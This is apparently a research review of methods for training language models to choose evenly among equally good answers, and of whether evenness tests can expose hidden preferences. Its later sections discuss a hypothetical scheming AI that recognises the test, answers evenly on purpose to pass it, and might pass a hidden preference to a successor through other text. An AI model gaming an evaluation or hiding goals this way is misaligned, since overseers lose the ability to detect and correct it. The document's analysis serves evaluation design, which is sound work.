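Ordinary supervised training gives a model one example answer for each request. In the method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, the model trains on every valid answer at once, each weighted by the probability it ought to have. Training minimises the cross-entropy

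L = −Σ p*(y) · log p(y)

where p*(y) is the target probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's own. This loss equals the entropy of the target plus the KL divergence between the target and the model. Training can't change the first part, so the loss reaches its minimum when the two distributions match.

Before this training, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B both picked 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. A model that picks 5 with a probability of exactly 60% and splits the rest equally has a loss of 2.85, while an even model has the minimum loss, 2.30. If each number is a single token, a training step changes each answer's raw score in proportion to p*(y) − p(y), the target probability minus the model's probability. For the 60% model, this difference is −0.5 for 5 and about +0.06 for each other number, so training lowers the score for 5 and raises the others.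 A plain reward for correctness can cause drift in the opposite direction.

After training, the models chose almost evenly on the request they were trained on. Entropy, which can't exceed 2.30 for ten numbers, rose from 1.16 to 2.28 for Gemma, from 1.07 to 2.29 for Llama-2 and from 1.88 to 2.30 for Mistral-7B. Training took at most 50 steps and adjusted a LoRA adapter with less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Without training, the models would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy.

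A model could achieve this by memorising one prompt, so Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, then tested it with new wordings and new ranges. It chose almost evenly from 1 to 45. On ranges that started at a higher number, such as 154 to 204, it chose much more evenly than before training. In a separate test, they trained models on 200 first names from US birth records, and most of the names the models then produced were not among the 200.

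### Leaving one kind of task out

A harder test used prompts for six kinds of task, such as naming a random fruit or a random date in June. The researchers trained each model on five kinds and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the average entropy on the kind left out.

| Task left out of training | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 3.20 | 5.03 | 3.24 | 5.57 |
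| Countries | 1.58 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 2.73 |
| Fruits | 1.96 | 2.82 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Days and dates | 1.82 | 2.71 | 1.47 | 2.81 |
| Numbers | 1.28 | 2.65 | 0.91 | 2.70 |
| Occupations | 1.59 | 3.40 | 3.21 | 4.68 |

Entropy rose in every case. On numbers, Llama-2 went from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally likely answers to about 15, although it was trained only on things like fruits and names. Countries and fruits improved noticeably more when the training included them. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of writing and reasoning, barely changed.

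The training also made choices within longer pieces of writing more even, but much of the imbalance remained. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2 for 1,000 random biographies of fictional people. Before training, 966 of the people were women and 764 were born in 1985. After training on the six kinds of task, which did not include biographies, 762 were women and 211 were born in 1985. A third version of the model, trained directly on balanced lists of biographical details, produced 487 women. Only this direct training removed the imbalance between men and women.

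### Calibration Fine-Tuning

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to distributions of many shapes, most of them uneven. Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has four steps.

1. Write a prompt that names a distribution and its parameters, such as a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and asks for exactly one number from it.
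2. List the valid answers as text, to five decimal places, and compute the probability of each. If the list is too long, keep evenly spaced values.
3. Turn these probabilities into soft or hard targets.
4. Train a LoRA addition on the targets and leave the original parameters alone.

Soft targets give the model the right probability for every possible next token. To compute them, the researchers arrange the answers in a tree, in which each branch is a token and answers with the same beginning share a path. After any sequence of tokens, the target for the next one is

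q(next token) = (total probability of the answers that continue this way) / (total probability of the answers still possible)

Stopping counts as one of the possible next tokens.

Suppose a model has to choose evenly from the integers 1 to 100 and writes one digit per token. Twelve of these integers begin with 1 (1, 10 to 19, and 100), so the first digit should be 1 with probability 12/100. Each digit from 2 to 9 begins eleven integers, so each should come first with probability 11/100.

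| Written so far | Integers still possible | Targets for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | "1": 12/100; each digit from 2 to 9: 11/100 |
| 1 | 12 | stop: 1/12; "0": 2/12; each digit from 1 to 9: 1/12 |
| 10 | 2 | stop: 1/2; "0": 1/2 |
| 2 | 11 | stop: 1/11; each digit from 0 to 9: 1/11 |

After a 1, the digit 0 needs twice the probability of any other digit because it leads to both 10 and 100. The probability of 100 is then 12/100 × 2/12 × 1/2, or 1/100, and the probability of 17 is 12/100 × 1/12, which is also 1/100. A model that treated all possible next steps as equally likely would be slightly wrong, since 10 and 100 would each come up half as often as the other integers. The same error would skew its choices far more on the range from 0 to 19, where more than half of the integers begin with 1.

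For each training example, the researchers draw one answer from the target distribution and follow its path through the tree. At every step, they measure the KL divergence between the target distribution for the next token and the model's. The loss is the average of these divergences along the path. Baldelli and colleagues show that a model minimises this loss, like the loss of Zhang and colleagues, exactly when its distribution matches the target.

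Training on hard targets doesn't require a tree. The researchers drew answers at random from the target distribution and trained the model on each as if it were the correct reply. An example with the reply 42 only raises the probability of 42, but over many draws the effects balance out to give the target distribution. Each example carries less information this way, so the researchers used 32 fresh draws per prompt and about ten times as many training steps, 1,988 instead of 189.

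### Results on numbers

The study trained twelve instruction-tuned models, with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. Some of the new families were closely related to the training families, but others, such as a mixture with four separate peaks, were not. Each model gave 1,000 separate answers to each of 36 test prompts, at temperature 1.

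Baldelli and colleagues measured error as the Wasserstein distance from the target, divided by the width of the target's middle 90%. Both kinds of training typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B, the error fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and to 0.116 with hard ones. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a uniform or Gaussian target with this many answers, so the trained model's errors were still much larger than chance alone would produce.

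The improvement did not depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried four prompts, including one phrased as a question and one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every trained model did better on its worst prompt than the original model did on its best, as measured by next-token probabilities.

The training does more than raise the temperature, which can't move an answer from near the bottom of a model's ranking to the top. Even when the researchers used the best of seven temperatures for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, the original model beat both trained versions only for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. The trained models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before, or better, in almost every case. Flattening all their probabilities should have made them worse at this.

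### Random cities and weekdays

To test whether training on numbers also affected how models choose words, the researchers wrote 102 requests such as "Name a random city" and made each request 100 times. For Qwen3-14B, the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 after training with soft targets. The number rose for all twelve models with soft targets and for eleven with hard targets.

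The number of different complete answers is a better guide to variety than the number of possible first tokens, because more first tokens do not guarantee more varied answers and some may begin nonsense. The number of different answers rose clearly for eight of the twelve models and fell for three (Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models). The table shows five of the twelve, all with soft targets. It also includes the share of usable questions from a separate task in which the models wrote a multiple-choice question.

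| Model | Error on new distributions | Different answers per 100 | Usable multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 → 0.24 | 57 → 45 | 48% → 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 → 0.10 | 11 → 49 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 → 0.10 | 6 → 40 | 100% → 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 → 0.20 | 36 → 19 | 95% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 → 0.15 | 36 → 73 | 100% → 21% |

The original error for Llama-3.2-3B comes mostly from a few absurdly large numbers, so its apparent 26-fold improvement means little.

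Training made the models' choices more varied, but still not even. When asked for a random weekday, the original Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time. After training, it gave its most common day about 40% of the time, compared with 14% for an even choice among seven days, so its total variation distance from uniform was still at least about 0.26. For cities, which have many more possible answers, Gemma-3-27B's top four made up 74% of its answers before training, 15% after training with soft targets, and 24% after training with hard ones.

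Baldelli and colleagues also tested four of their trained models on the tasks from the 2024 study, measuring entropy over the valid answers as a fraction of its maximum. Soft targets raised the average across the six kinds of task from 0.24 to 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.30 to 0.83 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.20 to 0.74 for Gemma-3-12B and from 0.57 to 0.81 for GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues' method, trained each time on the five kinds of task not being tested, did better than soft targets on two models and worse on the other two. The two methods were within 0.04 of each other on requests for numbers, which are the closest to the integer task in the LessWrong proposal.

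This result is surprisingly good, given that the training never mentioned a fruit or a country and mostly used uneven targets. A web summary of an earlier version of the study, Chandar Research Lab's *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, suggests that the models had already learned about the distributions in pre-training and then learned a general ability to sample from them. That explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not check it by examining the models' internals.

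Longer training seems to narrow the effect. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the soft-target training on four models with about ten times as many steps. The models' error on familiar families with new parameters fell further, from 0.074 to 0.044 for Qwen3-14B. But on the open-ended requests, the median number of first tokens covering 90% of that model's probability dropped from 211 to 54, though this was still well above the original 2. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who trained until the error on familiar families was as low as possible could therefore lose part of the benefit on other requests.

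### Where the training did harm

In the multiple-choice task, each model wrote 1,000 medical questions in separate responses, with instructions to give four options and spread the correct answers evenly across positions A, B, C and D. Among the usable questions, training with soft targets clearly improved the balance for four models, and training with hard targets did so for two. The balance became clearly worse for Llama-3.2-3B, whose TV rose from 0.07 to 0.19.

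Those figures exclude replies that did not follow the required format, which soft targets made more common in seven of the twelve models. GPT-OSS-20B had the best balance, with a TV of 0.06, but only 21% of its replies were usable. If each unusable reply counts as an error, its TV rises from 0.17 before training to 0.79 after. The problem isn't inevitable, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B improved without it.

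Arithmetic scores fell most consistently. On a sample of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the estimated average score across the twelve models fell from 0.65 to 0.53 with soft targets and 0.55 with hard ones, even when any correct final number counted regardless of format. Much of this drop comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which fell from 62% correct to 2% with soft targets and 3% with hard ones, enough to lower a twelve-model average by about 0.05. Qwen3-14B rose from 86% to 90% with soft targets, a change small enough to be chance.

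Baldelli and colleagues suspect that the models learned to reply briefly because every training example was a number without any reasoning. If so, the drop in performance has little to do with randomness. Mixing in ordinary worked problems might prevent it, but they did not test this. Average performance on general knowledge and common-sense questions rose slightly.

Small models had the most trouble. After training, Qwen3-0.6B gave fewer different answers to open-ended requests, and Llama-3.2-1B went from 53 different answers per 100 to 18. With soft targets, Qwen3-0.6B could no longer write any usable multiple-choice questions, and it occasionally produced enormous numbers, which raised its error on familiar families with new parameters from 0.73 to 4.64. These results come from one training run per setting, and the published margins of error do not include differences between runs, so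 a single model's result could change if the training were repeated.

### What transfer means for the proposal

The hope in *Calibrating indifference* is that rewarding even choices on trivial tasks would remove preferences that matter elsewhere. Both studies support the first part of this, that training on some random choices makes others more even. But nearly all of their test requests explicitly asked for something random or balanced, so the models may have learned how to answer such requests while keeping their preferences.

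NoveltyBench, which tests variety in open-ended writing, is closer to ordinary use. Many of its prompts don't mention randomness, such as one that asks for the coolest second-generation Pokémon. The original Gemma-3-27B chose Typhlosion all ten times. The version trained with soft targets gave ten answers that the benchmark's classifier judged to be different, including Umbreon, Houndoom and Tyranitar, even though its training never mentioned Typhlosion. Across the benchmark, the combined score for variety and quality improved for eight of the twelve models.

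However, the models spread their answers regardless of whether those answers were equally good. When asked to recommend one car from 2023, GPT-OSS-20B with hard targets suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist. With soft targets, Qwen3-14B once named Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, though the capital is Abuja. The proposal calls for indifference only among answers that people value equally, but these models could not learn that limit because every training prompt asked for a random number.

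Neither study planted a preference in a model or tested whether training removed one. The nearest examples are the models' preferences for the Pokémon and for the women in the biographies, but nobody checked whether the models still favoured them in other situations, such as choosing what to write a story about.

Supervised training also requires a known target. For some tasks, the target is easier to write down than the result is to measure. For example, a model might have to put ten words in random order, where each word is one token. The tree gives every word a probability of 1/10 in first place, each remaining word 1/9 in second place, and so on, which defines the target without listing all 3.6 million orders. Neither study tried this task.

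Tie-equalisation is a poor fit for open-ended tasks such as essay writing. Suppose two essays are equally good and a trainer gives each a target of 50%. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model writes only those two essays, word for word. The trainer wanted to split the pair's existing probability equally, but minimising this loss also pushes their combined probability towards 100%. When no one can list the valid answers in advance, the trainer has to score the answers the model gives, as in reinforcement learning.

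## How can reinforcement learning reward an even spread?

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model gives, but a fixed score for each answer can't teach an even spread. The expected reward is

Σ pᵢrᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and rᵢ is its score. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so shifting 1% of probability from one answer to another changes the reward by the same amount whatever the model's current distribution. If 42 scores 1.01 and every other integer scores 1, the best a model can do is to return 42 every time. If 42 scores 0.99, the best it can do is never to return 42. An even spread is optimal only when all the scores are equal, and then every other distribution is optimal too, including one that always returns 42.

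When reward alone doesn't favour any distribution, a KL penalty favours the reference model's. A trainer could cancel this bias by adding −β log π_ref(y) to the score of each answer y. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives red four times the probability of green and four times that of blue, green and blue would each need to score 0.14 more than red. But anyone who can compute those probabilities for every answer could use supervised training instead.

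Without them, the reward for an answer has to depend on how often the model gives it. A trainer can estimate that frequency from several answers to the same request, which makes the reward a group reward.

### Scoring an answer against its group

Scoring a whole group of answers by how close its counts are to the target gives GRPO nothing to learn from, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say*. All the answers share one score, so every advantage is zero. As a workaround, they split 256 answers into four subgroups of 64 and compared the subgroups' scores. The median TV on most of the training tasks started and ended at 0.55, probably because each answer still shared its score with 63 others, so a rare answer got no more credit than the common ones in its subgroup.

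Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, instead give each answer its own reward. In their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), a valid answer earns

1 − (f − 1/N)

where f is the answer's share of the valid answers in the group and N is the number of options. An invalid answer earns −1.

Suppose a model flips a coin ten times and gets eight heads. Each head gets a reward of 1 − (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.7, and each tail gets 1 − (0.2 − 0.5), or 1.3. The average reward is 0.82, so each head has an advantage of −0.12 and each tail has an advantage of +0.48, and training shifts probability towards tails. If the group had split five and five, every answer would have had a reward of 1 and the probabilities would not have changed.

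GAPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as standard GRPO does, which makes them −0.5 and +2. This division removes information about the size of the imbalance. A group with six heads and four tails would have advantages of about −0.8 and +1.2, and the total push towards tails would be slightly stronger than with eight heads. A fair coin splits unevenly in 75% of groups of ten, so a model that already chooses evenly keeps getting strong pushes, which cancel out only on average.

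Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to pick one item from lists of 4 to 12. They then tested the models 100 times on each of ten new eight-item lists. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from uniform, a measure that compares two distributions with their average, was below 0.1. It was above 0.3 for the same models before this training and for the three commercial models they tested. The training also made answers more varied when the request didn't list the options. When asked 500 times for an item of some kind, such as a city or a celebrity, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

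Other habits weakened but didn't disappear. In a printed sample of ten jokes, the untrained model told the same joke about atoms every time, and the trained model told it five times.

### Groups that carry no signal

If a model returns eight different integers from 1 to 100, GAPO gives each a reward of 1 − (1/8 − 1/100), or 0.885. Because the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from groups with repeats. A perfectly uniform model returns eight different integers in 75% of groups, compared with 72% for a model that returns each odd integer 1.4% of the time and each even one 0.6%. The training signal for a tilt of this size comes from a slight excess of repeated odd integers, which becomes visible only over a great many groups.

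Larger groups provide more pairs to compare from the same number of answers. Sixty-four answers contain 2,016 pairs that could match if they form one group, but only 224 if they are split into eight groups of eight. However, if a trainer can generate only 64 answers per step, using one large group means each step covers one request instead of eight.

Even this doesn't work for the order of ten words, because there are 3.6 million possible orders and a perfectly even model would produce a repeat in only about one of every 1,800 groups of 64. The trainer would have to reward an even spread over something coarser, such as which word comes first, which has only ten possible values.

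The signal also vanishes when all the answers in a group are the same, and tuned models often start out close to giving identical answers. The tuned gemma-3-4b in Ansari's study returned 17 with a probability of 99.96%, so with 64 answers per group, only about one group in 40 would contain any other integer.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MaD-RL* when they trained a model to spread its solutions to mathematics problems evenly over five languages. The model initially wrote almost everything in English, so they first used supervised training to make all five languages appear. Even after that, a requested category fell below 2% of answers in some of their runs, and the reward no longer helps restore a category once it is missing from a group. An integer task that started from a model fixed on one number would probably need a similar supervised stage.

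### What subtracting the average does

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the group's average reward only reduces noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this isn't true of group rewards. The proof contradicts Anschel and colleagues, who argue that the subtraction is still safe because the reward's formula doesn't contain the model's parameters. An answer that differs from the rest of its group raises the others' rewards as well as its own. This raises the average that GRPO subtracts, so the answer loses part of its credit.

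A bonus for differing from the other answers keeps only a fraction of its intended weight in a group of K:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches a half.

For the integer task, the loss matters little. All valid integers are equally good, so nothing competes with the bonus, and by Gao and colleagues' formulas GRPO still moves toward an even spread whenever the group has more than two answers. With only two, it learns nothing, because both answers earn the same reward whether or not they are the same integer.

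The loss matters when answers also differ in quality. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0.9, and a trainer adds to each answer's score 0.2 times the share of the group's other answers that differ from it. The group's average reward is highest when the model gives the better answer 62.5% of the time. GRPO would settle at 79% with groups of eight, 87.5% with groups of four and 100% with groups of two. A small difference in score could therefore remove one answer, despite a bonus meant to keep both.

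The same paper proposes a remedy, Team-GRPO, which gives each answer K times the change it makes to the group's average reward. Gao and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B, using a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by a bonus for differing from its group. They sampled ten answers to each of 400 open-ended requests from NoveltyBench and counted the distinct answers.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of a single answer |
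|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO made the model's answers less varied, even though the reward included variety. With groups of two, increasing the weight on variety reduced variety further. Team-GRPO prevented this loss but added little variety beyond what the model already had. When asked ten times for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 seven times. The Team-GRPO model named six different primes in ten answers, while choosing evenly among the 15 primes would give about 7.5 on average.

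### Which distance should training shrink?

Arabi and colleagues derive their reward from a distance to the target, the sum of the squared differences Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where qᵢ is the target probability. Each answer receives

2 × (its target probability − its share of the other answers in the group)

In the coin example, each heads answer has seven other heads among the remaining nine answers, so it receives −0.56. Each tails answer has only one other tails among the remaining nine, so it receives +0.78. Leaving the answer itself out of the count removes a bias towards concentrated distributions. Before GRPO subtracts the average reward, the expected update is in the direction that reduces the squared distance fastest. The subtraction reintroduces a small bias, which can shift the final distribution by a TV of at most 0.016 with groups of 64.

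When the target is even and the answers are valid, this reward and GAPO's give advantages that differ only by a constant factor. GAPO counts an answer within its own share, but this adds the same 1/K to every answer's share in a group of K, and the subtraction removes it. In practice, Arabi and colleagues' version differs because it also handles uneven targets and leaves out the division by the spread.

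Kulkarni and colleagues repeat the derivation for other distances. Forward KL, the divergence used in the earlier measurements, puts the target distribution first, and reverse KL swaps the two distributions. The table shows what each reward would give two of five options in a group of 32 answers, when each option should have a 20% share.

| Distance | Option with 16 of 32 answers | Option with 1 of 32 answers |
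|---|---|---|
| Squared difference (GAPO's) | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Forward KL | −0.60 | +5.40 |
| Reverse KL | −0.92 | +1.86 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.18 | +0.65 |

The squared difference gives a rare option only slightly more reward than an option near its target, while forward KL gives the rare option an enormous reward. With only two options, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would make all four reward functions equivalent, so the choice among them matters only when there are three or more options.

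The inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues is the forward KL reward in another form. It divides an answer's reward by the answer's share of the group. This cancels the multiplier pᵢ that makes common answers grow faster, so the model learns to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Answers with equal rewards become equally likely, and answers with similar rewards get similar probabilities, such as 53% and 47% for two answers that score 1 and 0.9.

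Choosing answers in proportion to their reward works well when a wrong answer earns 0. It fits badly with reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged, but it would change the split between two answers that score 1 and 3 from 25/75 to 46/54.

### Results and costs

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the four rewards on Qwen3-4B with requests to name one item from a set of five, such as the oceans. On new requests, forward KL came closest to the target in all sixteen comparisons and the squared difference came last in fourteen. When they added a reward for correct answers in mathematics and programming, reverse KL did best in five of six cases. Forward KL may therefore have an advantage only on tasks like the integer request, where every valid answer is right. Requests that named all five options were also much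 easier than those that left the model to recall them.

On the mathematics tasks, the model's solutions were spread almost evenly over the five languages after the supervised stage. Training on correctness alone, without a group reward, then concentrated them in Chinese on one set of problems and in Spanish on another. With any of the four group rewards, the spread stayed close to even. But across the mathematics and programming tasks, the group rewards lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the model is better in some languages than in others, so the options weren't equally good.

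Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for about an hour on one GPU, with groups of 64. They report excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would get with the same number of answers. On families of distributions not used in training, median excess TV fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues' supervised method, trained on the same requests, reached 0.41 but did far more damage elsewhere.

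| | Excess TV | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty, which may have helped protect the model's other abilities. But when the same researchers trained on survey answers and on draws from urns, the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

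In another of their tasks, the request lists parents and their children, and the model has to return a random pair of siblings. It must work out the valid pairs before it can choose evenly among them, as it would with word orders. Training removed only 35% of the excess TV in one run and 39% in another, while the best change to the sampling settings removed 5%. Training removed 79% on the training distributions from most of the distribution families, where the model doesn't have to work out the options first.

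GAPO's effects on other abilities were mixed. On school mathematics problems, the larger model's score rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when any clear final answer counted, but fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict formatting rules. Its score on a harder general knowledge test fell from 67.5% to 65.6%. Each test used only about 200 questions, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues measured coverage, the share of valid answers a model finds, rather than how evenly it chooses among them. In a task that involved finding causal diagrams consistent with some data, inverse probability scaling recovered 44% of the valid diagrams, compared with 16% for GRPO. In a three-dimensional reconstruction task, it recovered 90%, compared with 32%. On the causal task, recovery was 18% with groups of 4 and between 33% and 44% with groups of 16, depending on a setting that limits extreme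 rewards. Groups of 32 or 64 did no better than groups of 16.

### Equalising texts or kinds of text

Tie-equalisation would extend this approach from integers to any two answers that raters judge equally good. An integer answer is almost the same thing as its text, but the model could express an essay's idea in countless ways, so each exact text has a tiny probability.

Length alone can create a large gap in probability between two texts. Suppose a model gives each token of two essays a probability of 0.8. A 200-token essay then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and a 220-token essay is 87 times less likely. Equalising the two would teach the model to favour the exact wording of the longer essay, even though the original gap didn't reflect a preference for the shorter one's content. A reward based on counts would have no effect, because neither text would ever appear twice in a group.

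Equalising the probabilities of texts can even create the kind of preference that the LessWrong proposal aims to remove. For example, a model might write about owls half the time and dogs half the time, but be able to produce four times as many different texts about owls. For simplicity, we can assume that all texts about the same animal are equally likely.

| | Owl essays | Dog essays |
|---|---|---|
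| Possible texts | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of all essays, before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each text, before | 0.5 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Probability of each text, after equalising | 0.8 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Share of all essays, after | 80% | 20% |

The training would turn an evenly balanced model into one that writes four owl essays for every dog essay. A model that already had that preference would pass a check on individual texts, because each of its owl essays would be as likely as each of its dog essays.

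Ordinary GRPO has a similar weakness. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards at both. After GRPO training, the model almost always went to the goal with more paths. Inverse probability scaling balanced the goals because it counted arrivals at each goal regardless of path, but the model still used only a few of the paths to each.

The objective that matches the proposal's purpose is therefore an equal probability for each kind of answer:

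P(kind) = Σ π(y), over every text y of that kind

The trainer doesn't have to compute this sum. Arabi and colleagues prove that when rewards depend only on the kinds of answers in the group, the expected update depends only on the total probability of each kind. The trainer only needs a program that sorts sampled answers into kinds and counts them.

Several projects already sort long answers this way. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward designed to produce equal numbers of each type of story, classified by genre, style and tone. The reward also encourages variety in the names of characters and other entities. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, which uses a trained classifier to group answers by more than their wording.

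### Who decides that people are indifferent?

What counts as an even spread depends on how someone divides the outputs into kinds. If the kinds are "mentions owls" and "doesn't mention owls", an even spread requires half of all essays to mention owls, which no one wants. If the kinds are a hundred different animals, owls should appear in 1% of essays about animals. The integer request avoids this problem because it specifies the options. For essays, a person has to choose both the kinds and their target shares, and neither can be inferred from indifference between two essays.

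Ratings are also weaker evidence of indifference than they look. A tie between an owl essay and a dog essay is evidence about only those two texts. To conclude that people don't care about the animal, a trainer would need ties across many pairs that differ in little else. The trainer also can't sort essays into kinds by linking one tie to the next. Suppose raters can't tell apart essays whose quality differs by less than one point. In a series of eleven essays, each 0.9 points worse than the one before, every neighboring pair would tie, but the first essay would be nine points better than the last.

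An even split of votes can also hide strong opinions. If half the raters insist on owls and half on dogs, the average looks like a tie although nobody is indifferent. A midpoint on the rating scale would distinguish disagreement from indifference, but it wouldn't settle what the model should do. One option is to copy the split. Gao and colleagues did this with survey questions from many countries, and Team-GRPO reduced the squared distance from people's answers from 0.20 to 0.08. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49 because the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Copying the split makes the model represent a disagreement, which is a different aim from removing a preference no one intended.

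The kinds also have to cover the preference that the trainer hopes to remove. A reward that balances genre and tone would not reduce a preference for owls if owls appeared equally often in every genre and tone. Equalising kinds works on the right quantity, but unlike equalising individual texts, it requires someone to guess in advance what the model might like.

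## What would a pass or a failure show?

Failing an evenness test is evidence of a hidden preference only if models with hidden preferences fail more often than models without them. A hidden preference here means one that could affect a model's behaviour outside the test, such as a love of owls. A model that returns 42 too often has a leftover preference for 42, but this matters to the argument only as a possible sign of a wider preference.

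A failure can be weak evidence of a hidden preference. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden preference, and 99 of those fail the test. Of the other 900, 855 (95%) also fail because of ordinary number habits. That makes 954 failures, 99 of them from models with a hidden preference, so a failure raises the probability of a hidden preference from 10% to only 10.4%. A pass is more informative but rare. Only 46 models pass, and one of them has a hidden preference, so a pass lowers the probability to 2.2%.

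A high failure rate among harmless models is realistic. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested failed almost every time, so either nearly every current model has a hidden preference that skews its answers or most failures have another cause. Adding number tasks helps little. Failing ten independent tasks would raise the probability only to about 14% at the invented rates, and number tasks aren't independent, because the same habit can affect all of them.

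### How large a gap would the test need?

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a failure in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (failure rate with a hidden preference / failure rate without one)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a failure would raise it to 50% only if models with a hidden preference failed nine times as often as the others. The table starts from 10% each time, and all its failure rates are invented.

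| Failure rate with a hidden preference | Failure rate without one | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 11% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The test in the last row misses half of the hidden preferences, but few harmless models fail it, so a failure is far stronger evidence of a hidden preference than a failure on the test in the first row.

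Using the TV itself instead of a pass mark has the same problem. Suppose that harmless models have an average TV of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a hidden preference raises the average by 0.02. If both groups follow a bell curve, even a model with a TV of 0.90, which is very uneven, has only a 12.6% probability of having a hidden preference. For the TV to be strong evidence of a preference, the preference's effect would have to be large compared with the ordinary differences between models.

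An examiner can reduce those differences by comparing a model with a copy saved before a particular training stage. Any change beyond sampling noise must come from that stage. The change could still be a new number habit, since instruction tuning often changes a model's favourite integer without any sign of a wider goal.

### Passing with the preference intact

A model can pass by learning to spread its answers when asked for something random, while still favouring owls the rest of the time. Similarly, a person who loves owls can draw an animal's name from a hat. A model might also pass because its preference never affected its numbers.

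The scheming AI in the LessWrong thought experiment is even harder to catch, because it knows about the test and could answer evenly on purpose. Training for evenness might still help, because the AI can't use perfectly evenly distributed numbers to pass the love of owls to a successor. But it could use other kinds of text.

### Training on the test

Evenness is hardest to interpret after a developer has trained for it. In the first invented example, few models passed, so a pass was informative. Suppose training cuts the failure rates to 3% for models with a hidden preference and 2% for the rest. A pass now lowers the probability of a hidden preference only from 10% to 9.9%. The training might also have removed some hidden preferences, which would make the starting figure of 10% too high, but a pass is almost no evidence that it did.

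Held-out tasks only partly answer this objection, by ruling out that the model has just memorised the right odds for integers. Supervised training already transfers from numbers to cities and weekdays, so the model could pass because it has learned a general skill of randomising on request, whether or not it still likes owls.

A held-out task also loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between models. If each trained version with a hidden preference has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who makes 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one that passes. Keeping that version and reporting its result would make a lucky pass look like a success. The developer needs a final set of tasks that were not used in training or selection.

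### Choices that nobody announces

The proposal is strongest when the test covers many choices in which the request never mentions randomness, such as naming the characters in a story or picking an example to explain probability. An examiner could repeat each request hundreds of times and sort the answers into kinds. If a model chose evenly among options that really are equal, in many unrelated areas and without training on such choices, an ability to randomise on request could not explain the result.

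Such a test would also cover choices that a hidden preference is likely to affect. A love of owls should change which animals appear in a model's stories far more than which integers it returns. If 80% of models with a hidden preference fail the broad test and 20% of the others do, a failure would raise the probability of a hidden preference from 10% to 31%, and a pass would lower it to 2.7%. A pass is about as informative as in the first example, but 74% of models would pass instead of 4.6%, so the test would be useful for far more of them.

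A scheming model would find this version of the test harder to recognise. The test would still miss preferences that appear only in rare situations. For example, an AI might treat animals evenly in stories but sacrifice people for an owl. Unannounced choices also bring back the problem of setting a target distribution, because the model is no longer asked to make every option equally likely.

### When are people indifferent?

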